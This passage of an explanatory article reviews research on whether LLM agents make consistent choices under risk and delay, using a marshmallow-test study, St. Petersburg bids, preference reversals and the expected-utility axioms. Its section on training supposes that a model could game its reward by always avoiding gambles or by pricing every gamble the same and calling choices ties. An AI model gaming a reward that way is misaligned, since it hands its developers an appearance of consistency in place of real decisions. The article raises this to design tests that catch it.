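The same researchers looked for time preference in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. From layer 26, they could tell with 99% accuracy whether a text had a short-term or a long-term outlook. Information about the prompt's time horizon was present throughout, and it turned into a commitment to one option where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Steering the activations at layer 22 made long-term answers about 3.4 times as likely relative to short-term ones. So the model represents time horizons in an orderly way but makes poor use of that representation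 when it chooses without steering. This result comes from one small model and should not be extended to the large ones that handled the deadlines correctly.

### One marshmallow now or two at the end

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) followed models over a sequence of decisions instead of asking one question. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one treat now or two for waiting. At each of 20 steps, the prompt told the model how many minutes had supposedly passed, and the model chose to wait or eat the marshmallow. Eating earned one point and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned two points.

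Eight models completed 84,540 runs across 64 prompt conditions. The conditions combined four versions of the character's age (child, adult, senior or none), four levels of desire for the marshmallow (from craving to none stated), two social settings (alone or able to see what other agents did), and two instructions that either required or merely allowed the model to use a tool for putting questions to itself.

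Most agents never gave up waiting. Leaving out their runs would make the agents look much less patient than they were, and treating those runs as claims at step 20 would invent claims that nobody observed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment, avoids both problems by calculating the hazard at each step, which is the share of the remaining runs in which the agent claims. The survival probability is the share of runs still waiting after a given step, and it equals the product of (1 − hazard) for every step up to and including that one.

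This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, can also use runs that stop early for unrelated reasons, counting each one for as long as it lasted. Suppose ten runs begin and two claim at step 1, so survival is 0.80. One run then crashes. If one of the seven remaining runs claims at step 2, survival falls to 0.80 × 6/7 = 0.69. In the marshmallow experiment almost no runs crashed, so the survival curve is the share of runs still waiting.

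A claim came at the first step in about 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%, so in roughly 11% it came later. These percentages appear to be averages over conditions, since the 14,025 claims amount to 16.6% of all runs. Bogdanov and colleagues report a median of about 17 steps before a claim, but this doesn't fit their average of 16.47 steps over all runs. Runs that lasted to the end account for most of that average, so the runs with a claim must have averaged fewer than five steps before it.

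An agent that waits and then claims gets the same single point as one that claims at once, but later. If waiting has any disadvantage, this is the worst available outcome. This behavior looks like dynamic inconsistency, and present bias seems an obvious explanation.

None of the three discount formulas predicts that an agent will wait at first and then claim the single point later. One point is available immediately at every step, while the delay before the two points shrinks. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.04 per step, the two points are worth 2/1.8 = 1.11 at the start and 2/1.4 = 1.43 halfway through, so an agent that chose to wait at first should have more reason to wait later. With k = 0.1, they are worth only 0.67 at the start, and the agent should claim the single point immediately. The exponential and present-bias formulas give the same pattern. Discounting can therefore explain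 claims at the first step but not later ones.

Small errors could produce the later claims. After the first step, an average hazard of about 0.7% per step is enough to lower survival from 94% to 82%. The sampling settings ruled out very unlikely tokens, so such errors would have to begin in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. However, a constant error rate does not fit Llama 3.1 8B or Devstral Small, because their hazard rose again near the end.

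To see what influenced the claims, the researchers used a hazard regression. It treats every step of every run as a separate yes-or-no outcome and estimates

log odds of claiming = baseline for that step + effects of the conditions and model.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The table shows how each change to the prompt multiplied the odds of claiming at a given step.

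| Change to the prompt | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 |
| No stated age instead of adult | 0.90 |
| No stated desire instead of craving | 0.24 |
| Must question itself, instead of may | 1.10 |
| Alone, instead of seeing other agents | 0.99 (not significant) |

At a step where an agent playing an adult has a 1% chance of claiming, the same agent playing a child has about an 8% chance. When the researchers removed both the ages and the desires, the agents waited to the end in nearly every run, so most of the claims depended on being told to play a part. A model playing a child who craves a marshmallow may hold out for several minutes and then give in because that is how such stories go. Bogdanov and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the models' stated reasons, which shifted from desire in early claims towards fatigue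 and weighing downsides in late ones.

Other agents' behaviour made no measurable difference to how often models claimed, so imitation is not the cause. It did change their explanations, since 5% of models that claimed alongside other agents cited what the others had done. Requiring models to question themselves made them slightly more likely to claim.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that more elaborate reasoning was more often self-contradictory, but the evidence is weak. Of the explanations with the highest density of reasoning words, 1.89% were self-contradictory, compared with 0.43% of those with the lowest, and the rank correlation was only 0.04. The list of reasoning words also includes "but" and "however", which a model is likely to use when it argues both sides.

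The models also differed widely, which the pooled rate does not show. Of the 13,780 claims with classifiable explanations, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 4,545, DeepSeek 3.1 made 3,350 and GPT-4o-mini made 15. All eight models are older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, and several date from 2024, so neither the average nor the ranking is a good guide to agents that firms would deploy now.

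Even a late claim does not necessarily break a plan, because agents in the design described in the paper are never asked to state one. An agent that waits at step 1 may intend to wait for all 20 minutes, or it may have decided only about the next minute. The 11% counts poor outcomes, some of which may involve no change of mind.

A revised version could test all three of Halevy's properties. The researcher would remove the personas and make one point available at step 20 and two at step 40. At the start, some copies of the agent would choose between those rewards, while others would choose between one point immediately and two after 20 steps. At step 20, forked copies of the first group would make their choice again, and only some would see their earlier answer. Letting the agent pay a small fee at the start to lock in the two points would show whether an agent that later takes the one point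 had expected to do so.

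## What causes the inconsistencies and what reduces them

If the sales agent chooses lead A but puts a higher price on lead B, the owner can avoid the conflict by no longer asking for prices. But this doesn't explain the conflict, and the same cause may produce another one in the agent's next task. At least five causes are plausible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
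|---|---|
| Imitation of human behaviour described in text | Errors run in the human direction, and change if the prompt describes people who behave differently |
| Recognition of a textbook problem | The pattern is strong with famous gambles and weak with new ones |
| Preference training, in which developers reward answers that people rate highly | The same questions get different answers before and after this training |
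| Failure to compute | Errors become more common when the odds are harder to work out, and rarer when the model writes out its working |
| Dependence on wording | Choices follow the order, labels or phrasing although the gambles stay the same |

Several causes may operate at once. An experiment that varies one of them can show that it affects a model's choices, but not how much of the model's everyday inconsistency it explains.

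### Copying a preference that costs money

*Mimicry without understanding* tested imitation by planting a preference that could not have come from a model's training data. The prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The researchers ran this test 400 times on two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, and switched which currency people preferred in half of the runs.

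The models copied people less often when doing so lowered the expected value, but they did not stop. When the sure amount was 10, copying did not lower the expected value, and 37.5% of runs took the sure amount in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, copying halved the expected value, and the share fell to 17.0%.

Copying might be sensible if people had some unstated reason to prefer one currency. In a second experiment, the models were therefore told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred Tenits.

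In a third experiment, the models read about people who were either reluctant or eager to accept coin tosses that could win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. After reading about the reluctant group, Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains, compared with about 0.93 times for the eager group. GPT-4o's figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the group's size from 43 people to 10,583 made no detectable difference.

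The researchers also showed the models published papers on loss aversion. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after reading one that reported almost none. *Mimicry without understanding* warns that research on biases could make models more biased. But the researchers prompted the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may simply have been following instructions.

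In all these experiments, the reports of human behaviour were in the prompt, so the experiments can't show how a model uses similar reports from its training data. They are more relevant to the sales agent's memory file, where a note that most firms prefer fixed fees could change the agent's choice even if it includes no reason why a fixed fee would suit this firm.

### A cautious answer to a famous puzzle

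In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, and each additional toss doubles the prize. Each possible game length adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and so on), so it is infinite. Yet people will pay only a small amount to play. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, most with reasoning turned off, for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10.

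The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses and paid $1,048,576 if none was heads. The expected value is then exactly $21. This time, 26 models were classed as bidding the expected value, a category that also includes any infinite bids.

The shortened game never pays more than the original, and it pays less whenever the first 20 tosses are all tails. Nobody should bid more for it, whatever their attitude to risk. The median bid for the original game was $10, so at least 11 models must have bid more for the shortened one. This is better evidence of inconsistency than the comparison with people, because Huang and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier studies and did not give people the same prompts.

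Models may bid low for the original game because they recognize it from the many texts that discuss how little people will pay to play. The shortened game has a finite expected value, which a model can calculate and report. A researcher could test this explanation by disguising both games, for example as contracts whose value doubles each time a customer renews.

The models' caution depended little on how rich they were supposed to be. Huang and colleagues told each model it was a farm-produce sorter, a nurse or a computer manager, occupations with very different incomes. Only four to six of the 28 models, depending on temperature, bid more with each step up in income.

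### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles, similar to well-known ones but with new numbers, and presented each pair as gains and as losses.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
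| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Some questions stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The questions also varied in the order of the options and in whether they asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical justification. Each model answered all 324 questions ten times.

The models from the leading companies fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much as a risk-neutral agent would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. People's choices barely correlated with the risk-neutral ones (0.14). No model closely resembled people, and the closest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with their choices.

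The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models, which supports the idea that dependence on wording is a cause of inconsistency in conversational models. Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models were more sensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, but their measure of this is misleading. Any agent that reverses its choice when gains become losses is scored as fully consistent. Someone who takes a sure $3,500 over the gamble, but gambles to avoid a sure loss of $3,500, therefore gets the top score, although this is the classic human pattern that prospect theory describes. A risk-averse person who takes the sure amount both times scores zero. This may be why people seemed surprisingly consistent on the measure.

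A better test keeps the final amounts the same. In one version of the test Bini and colleagues used, a model receives $1,000 and then chooses between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, it receives $2,000 and then chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the options are to end with $1,500 for certain or to have an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000, so expected utility theory requires the same choice.

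When Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with lists of past payoffs, all seven of these models became less like the risk-neutral agent and more like people. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Open-weight reasoning models also changed a lot. People instead became closer to risk-neutral. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the text is unlikely to have caused the problem.

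These results are consistent with a failure to compute, because a model has to work out the odds from the list. But a short list can also be misleading. In the first pair, the options' expected values differ by only 36 cents, while the difference between their averages over 20 payoffs has a standard deviation of about $15. An agent that picks the option with the worse true odds may therefore be responding sensibly to the list it saw. To distinguish this from a failure to compute, a tester should work out which option is better according to each list.

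The reasoning and conversational models may differ more in how noisy their choices are than in their risk attitudes. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with a sensitivity parameter like α in the logit rule. For stated gains, sensitivity was between 815 and 1,000 in the reasoning models and between 27 and 221 in the conversational ones, while the estimated curvature of utility was similar in all seven models. But three pairs of gambles are too few to establish this, and GPT-5.1's curvature estimate of 0.87 lies outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35.

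### What training changes

Three pairs of open-weight models offer evidence on the effect of training. Each pair has a conversational model and a related model of the same size trained for mathematical reasoning. When the odds were stated, the reasoning model had a far higher estimated sensitivity to gains in all three pairs.

| Model family | Conversational version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
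| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 726 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that mathematical training is a key difference between the groups. The advantage doesn't always carry over to a new format, since the Qwen2.5 mathematics model's sensitivity was only 7 with lists of payoffs. Reasoning models also tend to write out more working before they answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of that extra working.

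The history of the Olmo models suggests that mathematical training is not enough by itself. The developers built the conversational model from an early version of the reasoning model that already had a sensitivity of 1,000 for stated gains. After the first round of conversational training, the sensitivity fell to 309. Either that training weakened the model's ability to compare gambles, or the model stopped using that ability when it stopped reasoning at length.

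The evidence on preference training is mixed. Bini and colleagues gave 16 psychology questions to twelve models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions about preferences, but mostly rational answers to all ten about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers suggest that human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them with statistical questions. However, they did not compare models before and after feedback.

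Huang and colleagues came closer to that comparison by testing three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. At temperature zero, tuning lowered 25 of 48 bids but left 30 of 42 response patterns in the same category. At temperature 0.7, the number of human-like patterns fell from three to one after tuning. Tuning changed how much the models bid more than how they responded to changes in the game, which gives little support to the idea that it teaches a human attitude to risk.

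Whether better models become more or less human-like seems to depend on which models a study includes. Bini and colleagues found more human-like preferences in larger and newer models, but they tested no reasoning models, the type that Ge and colleagues found closest to risk-neutral. Bini and colleagues also used the original questions from psychology studies, which a model is more likely to recognise.

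### Four tests of rational choice

Tak and colleagues tested four conditions, or axioms, that together guarantee that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory.

| Axiom | Test | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Ask the same question with the options in both orders | The answer changes, or the model cannot compare the options |
| Transitivity | Ask about all three pairs among A, B and C | A over B, B over C and C over A |
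| Continuity | Offer a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raise the chance of $30 in steps of 5 points | More than one switch between the options |
| Independence | Add the same extra possibility to both options | The preference reverses |

The sales agent planned to charge the performance fee but then charged the fixed fee. This switch violated the independence axiom, because the chance of cancellation was the same for both fees.

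Models with reasoning turned on satisfied the axioms more often than models without it, across several model families and sizes. Part of this improvement may come from weaker position bias, since the completeness test counts every answer that depends on the order of the options as a violation. The continuity and independence prompts also instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. Passing those tests shows that a model can follow this instruction and do the arithmetic, but is weaker evidence of what it would choose without the instruction.

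When Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B gambles without that instruction, it still followed expected value closely as long as reasoning was on. But it priced objects inconsistently, setting lower selling prices than buying prices for the same objects, the opposite of the usual human pattern. A trader could profit by selling such an agent an object at its buying price and buying it back for less. The model also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one.

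### More reasoning

A higher reasoning setting cut the average rate of disagreement between choices and prices from 48.4% to 30.7% in the experiment on four commercial models. Asking for a longer explanation is less reliable. In Ge and colleagues' study, a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models towards risk-neutral choices, but a mathematical one often moved them back. The prompt asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards. Asking for the reasoning before the choice would test whether the order matters.

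Reasoning can also make answers less orderly. When Qwen3-4B chose between sooner and later payments, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a point where its choice flipped for far fewer questions when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. An owner who turns on reasoning for the sales agent should repeat the original test with new leads, then run it again with a list of past deals in place of the stated odds. The owner should also test a copy of the agent's context taken after a series of losses, because reasoning that works on an isolated gamble may not prevent loss chasing.

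### Telling the agent how to decide

Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. This made the models' answers about both preferences and beliefs modestly more rational, but adding other useful information to the instruction did not help.

Even that improvement is hard to interpret because of how the test with equal final amounts is scored. A model that gambles both times is as consistent as one that takes the safe option both times, but Bini and colleagues count only the cautious model as rational. An instruction could therefore raise the score by making a model more cautious without making it more consistent. Counting consistent gamblers separately would check for this.

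Huang and colleagues asked models to calculate the expected value of the St. Petersburg game before naming a price. In one version, the model had $10,000 and could play 100 times at the same price, so it could afford at most $100 a game. With the calculation, the number of models that bid this limit at temperature zero rose from 15 to 22 out of 28. Most models still gave finite bids for the unlimited game, while 25 were still classed as expected-value bidders in the shortened game, so the original contradiction remained.

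Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 73 of the 112 stayed in the same category. A human-like pattern would be a doubtful goal for the sales agent, since people also reverse their preferences.

### Asking for answers together

People sometimes decide better when they consider several similar choices at once. *Mimicry without understanding* tested this approach by asking GPT-4o to accept or reject all the coin tosses in one answer. The reported human behaviour then affected its choices only when the gain and loss were equal, so copying people no longer reduced expected value.

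Asking the sales agent for its choice and both prices in one call could work in a similar way, by making a conflict visible before the agent answers. But the agent might choose A and then adjust its prices to match, without using the odds any better. If the owner later asks for the price of B alone, the agent may give its old price again. The owner can check for this by varying which answer comes first, then asking for each one in a fresh call about new leads. If the answers agree only when the agent gives them together, the owner has to keep asking for them together.

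### Computing the decision outside the model

Choices and prices agree more dependably when both come from one calculation. The sales agent estimates the odds and payoffs, the owner sets r, and an ordinary program calculates the certainty equivalents. With r = 1 and $1,000 of wealth, lead A is worth $354 and lead B is worth $201, so the program picks A and prices it higher. Because the same values determine both the choice and the price, a preference reversal is impossible for any fixed set of estimates. If r stays fixed, losses can't change the risk attitude either.

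Inconsistency can still enter through the agent's probability estimates. If rewording the question leads the agent to give lead B a 25% chance of success instead of 15%, B's value rises to $358 and the ranking reverses. The owner should therefore apply the earlier tests to these estimates, using different wordings and asking again after wins and losses. Letting the agent override the program also makes inconsistent choices possible again. An override may still be justified, because Yamin and colleagues' medical cases showed that a model's actions can reflect information missing from its stated probabilities.

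### Training and steering

A developer could train a model towards a chosen risk attitude by rewarding the answers that a particular r implies. But if r = 2 favours the sure amount in most of the training questions, the model could learn to score well by always avoiding gambles. The sales agent's choice between the risky campaign and a sure $300 would reveal this, because at r = 2 the campaign is worth $333 and the agent should choose it. A proper test would include many such cases, with new amounts and odds, and repeat them after a long record of wins and losses.

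Another possibility is to reward a model whenever its choices and prices agree. This too can produce shortcuts, such as giving every gamble the same price and calling every choice a tie. Testing the model on pairs in which one gamble is plainly better would catch that. The tester should also leave one kind of question out of training, such as buying prices or lists of sure amounts, and check whether the model's answers to it agree with its other answers.

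Developers can also steer a model's activations instead of training it. Researchers failed to steer bets at a slot machine by changing a single layer, but Tak and colleagues had more success with emotions. They added directions associated with fear or anger to two layers of Qwen3-4B, and compared the results with those from prompts that told the model to feel the same emotion. Prompting the model to feel fear stopped it from gambling almost regardless of the odds. Steering it towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often when the odds improved.

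Steering can change a model's risk attitude, but in this experiment both methods slightly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger steering reduced it more. Steering can also damage the model's reasoning. When the researchers steered the larger Qwen3-8B towards fear, it misread a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow as a question about which was worse, and kept repeating itself. Anyone who uses steering to make an agent more cautious should check that it still understands simple questions and recognises gambles that are plainly better.

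### Consistent choices can still be bad ones

An agent that values every gamble by its largest prize will never choose one lead and price the other higher. It will choose lead B and price it at $2,400 every day, however small the chance of winning the contract. An agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies all four axioms, but it can't help an owner choose between them.

A rule to maximise expected value also produces consistent choices, but it makes the agent risk-neutral. The sales agent would pass a consistency test by picking the risky campaign every day, even though an owner with r = 2 would want the steady one.

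In the St. Petersburg game, an agent that maximises expected value will pay $100 for each of 100 games, even though this spends its entire $10,000 and gives it less than a 2% chance of winning that much back. It accepts the bet because extremely rare prizes are large enough to outweigh all the likely losses.

The owner therefore has to decide on the risk attitude before asking whether the agent applies it consistently. For example, the owner can choose between the risky campaign and a range of sure amounts, find the r that best fits those choices, and compare the agent's decisions on new gambles with their own. The owner's choices may also conflict with the prices they put on gambles, as many people's do, and the owner then has to decide which the agent should follow.
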